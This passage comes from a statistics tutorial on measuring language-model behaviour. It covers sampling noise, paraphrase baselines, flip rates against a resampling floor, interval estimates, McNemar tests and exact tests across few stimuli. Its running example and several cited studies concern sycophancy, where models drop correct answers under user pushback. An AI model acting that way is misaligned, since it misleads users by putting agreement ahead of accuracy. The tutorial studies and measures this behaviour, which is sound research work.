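Lowering the temperature reduces σ², but Miller advises against doing this to gain precision unless the lower temperature is itself the subject of the study. Suppose that on a true/false test the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. This removes the variance within questions, which repeated sampling could have averaged away, but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Only more questions can reduce the error that this variance causes.

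The average can change too. If the rates vary evenly from 1/3 to 1, their mean is 2/3. At temperature zero, three quarters of the rates round up to 1 and the rest round down to 0, so the mean becomes 3/4.

Both problems would affect the running example if its answers were single letters. At temperature zero, the model would always give the target answer on pressured A and B and never on the other four, which would raise the standard error of the pressured rate from 0.150 to 0.211. The mean effect would depend on neutral B, where the model gives the target answer in exactly half of samples. If it gave the target answer there at temperature zero, only A would show an effect and the mean would be 17 points. If it didn't, both A and B would show an effect and the mean would be 33 points. Repeated sampling gives an estimate of 23.75 points.

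When replies are longer, it is harder to predict the result of always choosing the most likely next word. Messing notes that this method can commit a model to an early step in its reasoning that does not reflect its usual range of answers. The single reply it produces may not even contain the model's most common answer.

A better way to remove σ² is to read the model's probability for each answer directly, if the provider makes it available. Miller recommends this when the model answers in one token without reasoning first. It is equivalent to drawing unlimited samples, and gives a standard error of 0.120 in the running example.

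### When sampling noise is the larger problem

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions from large benchmarks and split the variance of the difference in their scores into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from the randomness of the answers and corresponds to σ². Data noise comes from the choice of questions and corresponds to τ². Across many benchmarks, prediction noise was usually larger, so averaging several answers per question could make a comparison much more precise.

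Wang gives typical figures for two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The difference between their overall scores has a standard error of about 6 points. Either pairing the models' results by question or averaging repeated answers to each question lowers it to about 4, and doing both lowers it to 1 or 2. The gain was greater for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise.

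These comparisons have little data noise. Wang suggests this is because models trained on similar data with similar methods tend to do badly on the same questions, so the difference between two such models' scores varies little from question to question. Temperature also affects the mix of data noise and prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

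The running example agrees with Wang's finding for single samples, since σ² is 0.246 and τ² is 0.086. The standard error would be 0.235 with one sample per cell, 0.136 with ten and 0.124 with 40. Prediction noise is the larger source of variance only until m reaches about 3, so the finding supports taking several samples of each prompt but gives little reason to take a hundred.

Even the first few extra samples may help little when the stimuli are varied. If pressure always changed the answer to some questions and never to others, σ² would be close to zero and τ² very large, and a second sample would add almost nothing. If instead a trivial change of format has nearly the same small effect on every question, τ² is tiny and taking more samples is the right way to improve the experiment. Wang's data can't show which case applies to a new behavioural test, because they come only from benchmarks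 that score answers as correct or incorrect. Wang also doesn't adjust for related questions, and relies on having more than about 100 questions to turn standard errors into p-values.

### Paraphrases

A researcher with six stimuli may try to get thirty by writing five paraphrases of each. Paraphrases form a layer between stimuli and samples. If the effect varies between scenarios with variance τₛ² and between wordings of one scenario with variance τₚ², then v wordings of each of n scenarios, with m samples per wording in each condition, give a variance of

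[τₛ² + τₚ²/v + σ²/(vm)]/n.

Suppose half of the between-stimulus variance of 0.086 is due to wording. Using five paraphrases of each scenario, with eight samples of each paraphrase, would lower the standard error from 0.124 to 0.098. Treating the thirty prompts as separate stimuli would incorrectly give about 0.06, the standard error for thirty different scenarios. Adding more paraphrases could not lower the standard error below 0.085.

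How much a variant adds depends on how differently the model responds to it. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller's clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 questions are worth about 700 independent ones, well above 250. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on maintaining industrial equipment, about 45 questions come from each underlying rule. The average intraclass correlation was 0.896, so each set of 45 was worth little more than one independent question. Accounting for this correlation widened a typical margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

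Small changes in wording can still matter a great deal. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra punctuation, paraphrases and other changes meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Variation among versions of the same question accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each version ran only once, so these shares include sampling noise, and Romanou and colleagues treat them as upper limits on the effect of wording. Paraphrases often had less effect than typos. For Claude Opus 4.5, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points with the worst paraphrase and by 6.5 points with the worst word-level change.

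Paraphrases count as separate stimuli when the claim is about one scenario. If the question is whether pressure changes the model's answer to scenario A regardless of wording, the population is the possible wordings of A, and each paraphrase is one draw from it. The paraphrases must still ask the same thing, and Messing requires them to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. In the MMLU study, one of five prompt versions left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that version. Including it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

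A different problem arises when all six stimuli apply pressure with the same sentence, such as "I really think you're wrong about this." That sentence is only one of the many ways a user might push back, and adding stimuli doesn't average over the others. Messing's variance formula has a separate term for this variation, divided by the number of prompt versions rather than the number of items. The standard error of 0.124 leaves it out because a shared sentence produces no spread among the six effects. If the researcher writes a different sentence for each stimulus, the standard error includes this variation, but six stimuli can't show whether differences among the effects come from the scenarios or the sentences.

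## Measuring flip rates against the rate that resampling alone produces

The calculations so far have used the change in the target rate. Many papers instead report a flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the answer differs between two conditions. In the running example, the flip rate is 37%. However, two samples drawn under the same wording would differ 24% of the time, and this resampling floor accounts for most of the 37%.

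### What counts as a flip

The 37% comes from comparing single samples. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) defines the flip rate in this way, as the share of differing answers when every sample from one condition is set against every sample from the other. If the target rates are p and q, a pair differs with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

For stimulus A this is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

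Other researchers take the majority answer in each condition and count the stimuli where it changes. In the running example, the majority changes for A and stays the same for C to F. B is tied under neutral wording, so the flip rate is 17% or 33% depending on how the researcher breaks the tie. This measure counts a move from 51% to 49% as a flip, but not a move from 95% to 55%.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, measured both how often the majority answer flipped and how much the answer's probability changed. They reworded decision scenarios without altering the facts and compared the effect with that of a plain paraphrase. For Llama 3.1 8B, more vivid wording of an option flipped the majority answer in 17.4% of cases, and a paraphrase flipped it in 18.5%. In nearly all the paraphrase flips, the probability changed by less than 15 percentage points, but about half of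 the flips from vivid wording involved a larger change.

A flip rate can also count any change within a series of prompts. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotated the options of multiple-choice questions and counted a question as flipped if the model's choice changed under any rotation. Adding prompts to the series can raise this rate but not lower it. Under neutral wording, two samples of stimulus D differ 25.5% of the time, but ten samples contain at least one disagreement 80% of the time.

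The pairwise formula can be split to show which way the answer moved, which none of these measures does alone. Flips towards the target have rate q(1 − p), and flips away from it have rate p(1 − q). Averaged over the six stimuli, these are 30.5% and 6.8%. Their difference is q − p, the change in the target rate, which averages 23.75 points. Random flips in the two directions cancel, so this change needs no correction for the floor.

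Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, with a directional measure called the follow rate. This is the share of samples that match the answer the user asserted. They drew 20 samples per question because a model that adopts the user's answer in 20% of samples may never do so in its single most likely reply. Naming an answer in the objection raised the follow rate by 14 to 50 points. An earlier benchmark study had found different results for objections made before and after the model's answer, and attributed the difference to timing, but the earlier objections named an answer more often. When both kinds of objection named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five model conditions tested.

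If the question has a correct answer, a flip can be an improvement. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, report four flip rates, one for each combination of whether the model was right at first and whether the user's opinion is right. Their sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after a wrong opinion, and their correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after a correct one. Across 14 models, larger ones were better at resisting wrong opinions but no better at recovering from their own errors. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) also distinguishes between flips away from a correct answer and flips towards one.

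Rates that depend on the first answer have their own floor, which is the rate that resampling alone produces. If a researcher keeps only the trials in which the first sample missed the target, a fresh sample of the same prompt still gives the target with probability p. For neutral B, p is 50%, so half of these trials would look like capitulations even without pressure. Seo and colleagues avoided this by fixing the settings so that repeated runs gave identical answers, but the first answer then shows only one of the replies a model might give.

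### Deriving the floor

Two samples from a prompt with target rate p differ if the first gives the target answer and the second does not, or the reverse. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the floor, which is the flip rate that resampling alone produces, is 2p(1 − p). It is zero when the model always answers the same way and peaks at 50% when p is 50%.

The two conditions usually have different floors. Their average is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and subtracting it from the flip rate across conditions gives

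p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)².

The excess flip rate is therefore the squared difference between the two target rates. With more than two possible answers, it is half the sum of the squared differences across all answers. The running example gives the following percentages.

| Stimulus | Flip rate across conditions | Floor, neutral | Floor, pressured | Excess over the average floor |
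|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 82.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 64.0 |
| B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| C | 15.0 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| D | 32.5 | 25.5 | 37.5 | 1.0 |
| E | 14.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| F | 30.5 | 32.0 | 28.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 37.3 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 13.3 |

B shows why both floors matter. Pressure raises its target rate by 35 points, but it flips 50% of the time both across conditions and against itself under neutral wording, so a comparison with the neutral floor alone would suggest that pressure does nothing. This happens because, when the neutral target rate p is one half, a neutral sample disagrees with half of all samples from any other prompt, whatever that prompt's target rate.

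Squaring also gives large effects much more weight. A accounts for 80% of the total excess but only 56% of the total change in rate. A 10-point change in rate adds one point of excess, whether the rate rises or falls. The excess is useful for detecting whether a model responds to a change at all, even when the rate rises for some stimuli and falls for others. The change in rate is easier to interpret as a measure of the size of a one-way effect.

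The floor needs a small correction when we estimate it from data. Putting the observed rate into 2p(1 − p) in effect compares each sample with itself as well as with the others, and a sample never disagrees with itself. If x of m samples give the target answer, the share of distinct pairs that disagree is

2x(m − x)/[m(m − 1)],

which is m/(m − 1) times the uncorrected figure. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) uses this estimator for disagreement between classifiers. The share of pairs that agree appears in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) as a measure of a model's consistency over five runs.

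With 40 samples per cell, the correction makes little difference, raising the average floor from 24.0% to 24.6% and lowering the excess from 13.3% to 12.7%. With five samples per cell, the uncorrected floor would be a fifth too low on average, so a change of wording with no effect would seem to add about 5 percentage points to the flip rate. The corrected excess can be slightly negative for a single stimulus, as it is for E and F. These values should stay in the average because replacing them with zero would bias it upwards.

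### The floor at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero lowers the flip rate that resampling alone produces, but doesn't always eliminate it. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a small model on 3,380 questions, always choosing the most likely next token. Restarting the same system changed whether the answer was correct on 1.38% of questions, and sending the questions in a different order did so on 1.72%. Storing some intermediate results at lower numerical precision did so on 3.36%, although overall accuracy moved by only 0.13 points.

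The floor is an estimate, and a single pair of runs estimates it poorly. Rane's three pairs of restarts disagreed on between 25 and 62 questions. When the pair with the fewest disagreements served as the floor, Rane's check rejected an unchanged configuration. Rane recommends at least three runs, with every pair compared. With 40 samples per cell, the running example has 780 distinct pairs for each floor, although they come from only 40 independent draws.

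*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares rerunning a prompt with rewording it in ways that should not matter, using 150 tasks in which a model must call the right software function. The paper reports that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning at temperature zero. That ratio is misleading because it compares differences on single tasks with differences in a score averaged over all 150. Converted to flip rates, the results show that two rewordings disagreed on roughly 1% to 3% of tasks and two reruns on roughly 0.1% to 1.3%. For Llama 3.3 70B the two rates were almost the same.

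### The paraphrase baseline

Changing a prompt's wording can produce a higher flip rate than resampling alone, even if the factor under study has no effect. Replacing "he" with "she" changes a patient's gender, but it also changes the text, and almost any edit may change the model's answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, propose comparing the edit with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes a similar share of the tokens.

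They tried this on 919 questions from MedQA, a medical exam, leaving out questions for which gender was relevant. For an 8-billion-parameter model, swapping the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of answers and paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.27). For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.04). This is some evidence that the larger model responded to gender itself, although most of its flips would probably have occurred with a paraphrase too.

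Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They applied four kinds of edit to 100 patient descriptions and asked two models three yes-or-no questions about each. With five measures of change, this gave 120 tests. Only five remained significant against the paraphrase baseline after correction for multiple testing. All five came from the smaller model's response to more colourful language, and none involved gender.

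The length of the edit matters in this comparison. In a separate check on the question of whether a patient could manage at home, the flip rate from paraphrasing rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%. Matching worked well for the gender edits, but for most of the longest edits the paraphrase changed too little of the text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the surviving results for colourful language may therefore be somewhat too large.

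They also tested the edits against resampling, with 10 samples per prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded the resampling floor, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests used different measures, so the change of baseline may not explain all of the drop from 14 to 2.

The table sets out what each baseline controls for, including one from the next study.

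| Baseline | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, sampled again | Random variation between replies |
| A paraphrase of similar edit length | Random variation and general sensitivity to wording |
| An irrelevant sentence added to the prompt | Random variation and reactions to extra text |
| The same conversation with the pressure line deleted | Changes that occur when the model simply has to answer again |

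A factor may have an effect even if it does not exceed the paraphrase baseline. A paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning, and 100 descriptions give limited power. More importantly, most of these tests compare only the size of the changes. Paraphrases might push half of the answers towards "yes" and half towards "no", while a change of race pushes them all towards "yes" by the same amount. These changes are equal in size, but only the second is a consistent bias. In another reanalysis by Yang and colleagues, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios for the larger Llama model. No measure of size distinguished this from paraphrasing after correction, but the tests did not measure whether paraphrases also moved the average in one direction.

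A directional test can detect effects that barely change the flip rate. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Yet changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with very strong statistical evidence. The log-odds were usually so far from zero that a shift of this size did not change the answer.

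Raw flip rates cause a further problem when a researcher compares single samples. Let r be the target rate under the paraphrase. The flip rate from pressure minus the flip rate from the paraphrase is

(q − r)(1 − 2p).

This difference is zero at p = 0.5, however large the effect of pressure. For stimulus B, a paraphrase that left the rate at 50% would produce as many flips as the pressured wording. It is better to subtract the average resampling floor from each flip rate before comparing them. The comparison is then between (p − q)² and (p − r)², which for B are 12.25 points and zero. Several paraphrases per stimulus are better than one, since a single paraphrase may be unusually harmless or disruptive.

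### Pressure, answer format and the decision boundary

Even with a suitable baseline, a flip rate depends on how the researcher applies pressure and which questions are in the set. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, examined this with eleven models and about 760,000 replies. They replayed a conversation containing a question and an answer, added one line of pushback and asked for a final answer. The control was identical except that it omitted the pushback line. The effect of the pushback is the flip rate with that line minus the flip rate without it.

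This control is better than 2p(1 − p) when the earlier answer stays in the conversation. Models tended to keep that answer, so they changed it less often than if each answer were drawn independently. The formula would then set the floor too high and understate the effect of pressure. The choice of earlier answer also matters, because when Huang and Zhang replayed one that the model rarely gave, most models readily returned to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user wrote.

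The main questions were 240 short moral scenarios. Some pushback lines stated the opposite opinion, such as "I'm fairly confident this was wrong", and others only disputed the answer, such as "I don't think your answer is right". Ten models ranked in much the same order under different opinion lines (average correlation 0.82) and under different dispute lines (0.88), but the average correlation between an opinion line and a dispute line was −0.01. GPT-5 mini flipped 38.1 points more often than its control under one opinion line but only 4.7 points more often under a dispute line. A further test with 80 new scenarios and reworded lines found the same separation between the two kinds of line, so the separation does not depend on one particular wording.

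The answer format, or readout, changed this result. When the model had to answer yes or no, the correlation between opinion and dispute lines rose to 0.65. But pressure made many models more likely to answer "no", whatever the question. "No" means opposite things in reply to "Was this wrong?" and "Was this acceptable?", so if a test uses only one of these phrasings, a preference for the word can look like a change of judgement. When Huang and Zhang counted only the phrasing in which a flip required a "yes", the correlation fell to 0.34. Free replies with a fixed final line were less affected by this problem.

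They also measured how close each scenario was to the model's decision boundary, the point at which the model is equally likely to give either answer. Across the ten models, the effect of the opinion line was about 40 points larger for scenarios near the boundary than for those where all 21 preliminary samples agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on ten scenarios near the boundary and 25.5 points over the full set. Ok and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reordered options. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's top two choices had similar probabilities.

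Some of this follows from measuring effects in percentage points. Adding 1 to the log-odds of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 2% to about 5%. A set with many evenly balanced questions will therefore show more flipping than a set of clear-cut ones, even if the model responds equally to pressure in both. Clear-cut questions still matter because there are usually many more of them. They accounted for about half of the total effect for the three models most affected by the opinion line.

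With only six stimuli, one borderline question can dominate the result. Listing the neutral rate beside each effect shows readers how many stimuli were near the boundary. Reporting the pressure line and the answer format also helps, since another team that changes either one may rank the models differently.

### Intervals for one stimulus

For a given prompt, the number of target answers follows a binomial distribution. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate p̂ works poorly when there are few samples or p̂ is near 0 or 1. If none of 40 samples gives the target answer, p̂ is 0 and the interval has no width, which would wrongly imply that the true rate is exactly 0.

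Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, discuss three alternatives. For x target answers in n samples, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n).

Its centre is slightly closer to 50% than p̂ is, and it never extends below 0 or above 1.

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every true rate that an exact binomial test would not reject, with 2.5% allowed for error on each side. Its limits are quantiles of beta distributions:

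- The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), or 0 if x = 0.
- The upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x), or 1 if x = n.

The Bayesian Beta interval starts by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Given the data, the rate has a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval because Clopper-Pearson tends to be wider than necessary in simulations discussed later. The Python library SciPy can calculate all three.

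| Observed count | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 of 40 | 3.9–26.1% | 7.1–29.1% | 5.7–29.8% | 7.2–29.2% |
| 0 of 40 | 0–0% | 0–8.8% | 0–8.8% | 0.1–8.6% |
| 0 of 6 | 0–0% | 0–39.0% | 0–45.9% | 0.4–41.0% |

The model never gave the target answer to stimulus C under neutral wording, but the true rate could be nearly 9%. At that rate, two neutral samples would disagree about 16% of the time, so the floor of zero in the earlier table is also uncertain. The same upper limit of nearly 9% applies to the flip rate if a researcher replays one fixed answer 40 times under pressure and the model never changes it.

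The last row is about new stimuli. Suppose a researcher tests six stimuli and none changes its majority answer. If 39% of all such stimuli would flip, a random set of six would still include none that flip about 5% of the time. If 46% would flip, this would happen about 2.5% of the time. So more than a third of the population could flip even when all six tested stimuli are stable.

Entering all 240 pressured samples as independent would reduce the upper Wilson limit to 1.6%, but it would wrongly count repeated samples as new stimuli. This distinction also matters for very stable models. In one part of Huang and Zhang's study, GPT-6 Astra flipped in only 2 of 24,000 replies, but those replies came from 240 scenarios. If the two flips came from different scenarios, the upper Wilson limit for the share of similar scenarios that would produce a flip under the same tests would be about 3%.

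### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two yes-or-no outcomes for the same set of cases. It uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two outcomes differ. Let b be the number of pairs that change towards the target answer and c the number that change away from it. If the condition makes no difference, either direction is equally likely, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. For larger samples, the test compares

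(b − c)²/(b + c)

with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

McNemar's test detects a difference between the numbers of flips in each direction, so it can miss a rise in the total. In Rane's experiment, lower numerical precision turned 63 wrong answers into right ones and 61 right answers into wrong ones. The test gave p = 0.93, even though the precision change had roughly doubled the flip rate. To detect that increase, Rane had to compare the flip rate with the rate that resampling alone produces.

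*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions of the test by simulation and finds the exact version too conservative. Even with 100 pairs, its false positive rates are barely above 3% at a nominal 5%. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, comes closer to 5%. All versions assume that the pairs are independent.

Applying the test to pairs of individual samples in the running example gives the same overconfident result as the pooled analysis. If the first neutral sample of A is paired with the first pressured sample of A, and so on for 240 pairs, about 73 pairs on average would flip towards the target and 16 away from it, giving a z-score of about 6. The z-score also depends on the order of the samples, which is arbitrary. Rearranging them within each stimulus leaves b − c at 57 but changes b + c, so the same data could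 give a z-score anywhere from 5.5 to 7.4.

Using one majority answer per stimulus gives independent pairs if the stimuli are independent. But at most two of the six majority answers change, so the exact p-value cannot be below 0.5. This approach discards most of the information in the 40 samples about each rate.

Medical researchers have faced the same problem. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compares patients' answers with those of relatives over many questions. Since each patient and relative supply several pairs of answers, the ordinary McNemar test would understate the standard error. The study uses a version by Durkalski and colleagues that treats the whole set of pairs from one patient and relative as a cluster. If cluster k has nₖ pairs, the test statistic is

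[Σ(bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]² / Σ[(bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]².

When each stimulus is a cluster, (bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ is its stimulus-level effect, and the arbitrary order of the samples no longer matters. For the running example, the statistic is 1.425²/0.798 = 2.54, which gives p = 0.11. The statistic cannot exceed the number of clusters, so with six stimuli p cannot fall below 0.014, however consistent the effects are. The p-value also relies on a chi-squared approximation, which is rough with so few clusters. Exact tests on the same six effects avoid this approximation.

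## Exact and rank-based tests across stimuli

With only six stimuli, we can calculate an exact p-value by listing every result that chance could have produced and counting those at least as extreme as the observed one. This is called an exact test.

The tests start from the six stimulus-level effects of the running example, in percentage points: +80, +35, +15, +10, +5 and −2.5.

### Four tests on six effects

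If pressure makes no difference to any stimulus, the measured effects are noise, and each could as easily have had the opposite sign. Six effects therefore have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely sign patterns. Three exact tests count the patterns at least as extreme as the observed one, but they differ in how they measure "extreme".

- The sign test looks only at how many effects are positive, here five of six. One pattern has no negative effects and six have exactly one. Their seven mirror images, with every sign reversed, are just as lopsided, so p = 14/64 = 0.22.
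- Wilcoxon's signed-rank test first ranks the effects by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for F to 6 for A. It then adds up the ranks of the negative effects, which here gives 1. Only the all-positive pattern has a smaller sum. These two patterns and their mirror images give p = 4/64 = 0.0625.
- The sign-flip test recalculates the mean effect for all 64 patterns and counts those at least 23.75 points from zero. Again there are two patterns and their mirror images, so p = 0.0625.

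The table lists the seven patterns with at most one negative effect.

| Stimulus with a negative sign | Sum of negative ranks | Mean effect | Tests that count the pattern |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0 | +24.6 | All three |
| F (observed) | 1 | +23.8 | All three |
| E | 2 | +22.9 | Sign test only |
| D | 3 | +21.3 | Sign test only |
| C | 4 | +19.6 | Sign test only |
| B | 5 | +12.9 | Sign test only |
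| A | 6 | −2.1 | Sign test only |

The sign test gives a much larger p-value because it counts a reversal of A's 80 points the same as a reversal of F's 2.5. The other two tests give the same p-value here, but they can differ. If E had also been negative, the signed-rank test would give 10/64 = 0.16 and the sign-flip test 8/64 = 0.125. They would differ because reversing D alone is as large a change as reversing E and F together when measured in ranks (3 against 2 + 1), but a larger one when measured in points (10 against 7.5).

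The paired t-test divides the mean effect by its standard error, 23.75/12.4 = 1.92, and compares the result with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.11. The test assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution, and the large effect for A increases the standard deviation as well as the mean. If all 40 pressured replies to A had given the target answer, instead of 36, the mean effect would rise to 25.4 points, but the p-value would also rise, to 0.13. The three exact p-values would stay the same.

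The exact tests are instead sensitive to the smallest effect. F went from 8 target answers to 7. Had it gone to 9, all six effects would be positive and all three exact tests would give p = 2/64 = 0.031, while the t-test would give p = 0.10. If pressure has no effect on F, the observed difference is about equally likely to be positive or negative, so two replies out of 480 can determine whether the result is significant at the 5% level.

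### The smallest attainable p-value

The strongest result possible with n stimuli is that all n effects have the same sign. Only the all-positive and all-negative patterns are then extreme enough to count, so the smallest attainable two-sided p-value is

2/2ⁿ.

The smallest possible two-sided p-value in an exact paired test across stimuli is 0.0625 for five stimuli, 0.031 for six and 0.0078 for eight. With five stimuli, the test can't reach significance at the 5% level, even if pressure moves the target rate from 0 to 100% on every stimulus and the researcher draws 4,000 samples per cell.

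A researcher who fixed the expected direction in advance can count only the patterns in that direction. This halves the minimum p-value to 1/2ⁿ, or 0.031 in the running example, for the signed-rank and sign-flip tests. Choosing the direction after seeing the results would double the false positive rate.

A p-value at its minimum shows that every effect went the same way, but not how large the effects were. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 simulated agents on a circle. At each step, a language model read a description of where the other agents were and chose whether its agent should advance, stay or move back. GPT-5.4 mini lined the agents up almost perfectly when it read a short numerical summary, with an average alignment of 0.999 out of 1 in one setting. Alignment was lower with two kinds of histogram,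 averaging 0.710 and 0.382.

This part of the study used 122,400 replies, but Ezaki and colleagues took the six random starting arrangements as the units. The summary did better than both histograms from every starting arrangement, so both comparisons gave p = 0.03125, although one difference was twice the other. A single contrary run would have raised the sign test's p-value to 0.22. They also report two more such comparisons from a second setting and do not correct for making four tests, which matters when the p-value cannot go below 0.03125.

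*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also has many results at the minimum p-value. The paper tests whether rephrasing a prompt makes models' answers more varied, and compares the phrasings in 108 combinations of topic, scale and measure. These combinations reuse the same 12 topics, so the topic is the unit of analysis, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value from a sign test is 1/2¹² = 0.00024. For two of the three scales, 25 of 30 sign tests reached this value because the new phrasing beat the baseline on all 12 topics.

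Using more conditions per stimulus lowers the smallest attainable p-value. Ezaki and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude and shuffled all three description labels within each starting arrangement. Three labels have six possible orders, so the six starting arrangements gave 6⁶ = 46,656 possible labelings. Applying the same order to every starting arrangement only renames the conditions, so the smallest attainable p-value was 6/46,656, or about 0.0001. This procedure tests whether the descriptions differ at all, and further comparisons are needed to find out which ones do.

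### Two separate sets of stimuli

When the two conditions use different stimuli, there are no pairs to flip, but the researcher can shuffle the condition labels across stimuli. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, trace the idea to Ronald Fisher's experiment with a colleague who claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a guesser would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70.

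A label-permutation test calculates the difference between the two groups' average rates for every way of assigning the labels to the stimuli. The Mann-Whitney test does the same with ranks, or equivalently with the number of pairs in which a pressured stimulus has the higher rate. For two groups of n stimuli, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n stimuli from 2n.

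| n | n stimuli, each in both conditions | n different stimuli in each condition |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0022 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.00016 |

The second design needs twice as many stimuli, and its lower minimum p-value does not make it more sensitive. Suppose the twelve rates in the running example had come from twelve different questions. The pressured stimulus has the higher rate in 27 of the 36 pairs, counting each tie as half, and the Mann-Whitney test gives p = 0.17. The label-permutation test on the means gives p = 0.21, compared with 0.0625 for the paired sign-flip test, because differences between questions now count as noise.

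Both tests are exact if the two sets of rates come from the same distribution, but equal averages alone don't guarantee this. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that a permutation test of means can have the wrong false positive rate even in large samples when the groups differ in both size and spread. For example, if the rates have a standard deviation of 30 points in a group of 20 stimuli and 10 points in a group of 80, the paper's formulas imply a false positive rate of about 25% at a nominal 5%. Groups of equal size avoid this problem in large samples.

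### Ties, zeros and mid-p values

With 40 samples per cell, every effect is a multiple of 2.5 points, so ties are common. In the signed-rank test, tied effects share the average of their ranks. If F had gone from 8 target answers to 6, its effect of −5 would tie in size with E's +5, and each would have rank 1.5. The pattern with E negative and F positive would then be as extreme as the observed one, and p would be 6/64 = 0.094. Standard tables for the test assume no ties, so counting the patterns directly is safer.

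If F had stayed at 8, its effect would be zero. The sign test and the usual signed-rank test drop zeros, leaving five positive effects and p = 2/32 = 0.0625. The sign-flip test can keep the zero, but reversing its sign changes nothing, so p is still 0.0625. The smallest possible p-value therefore depends on the number of non-zero effects.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example with many zero effects in *Objects Without Morphisms*. They asked models to restate mathematical results in the language of a more general or more specialised field, and checked whether the new version covered more cases than the original. For one pair of fields, Claude Opus 5 broadened the claim 60 percentage points more often when moving to the general field than when moving to the specialised one. The sign-flip p-value over 15 statements was 0.004, which is the minimum for nine non-zero effects (2/2⁹).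 Fifteen non-zero effects in the same direction would have given 0.00006.

The mid-p version of the sign-flip test gives half weight to patterns exactly as extreme as the observed one. For the running example, the mid-p value is 3/64 = 0.047, just below 5%. But with six stimuli, 4 of the 64 patterns have a mid-p value that low, so the false positive rate is 6.25%. Mid-p values make exact tests less conservative, but they don't guarantee that the false positive rate stays below the chosen level. With so few patterns, a researcher who switches to mid-p after seeing the ordinary p-value is in effect choosing whether the result is significant.

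### Drawing sign patterns at random

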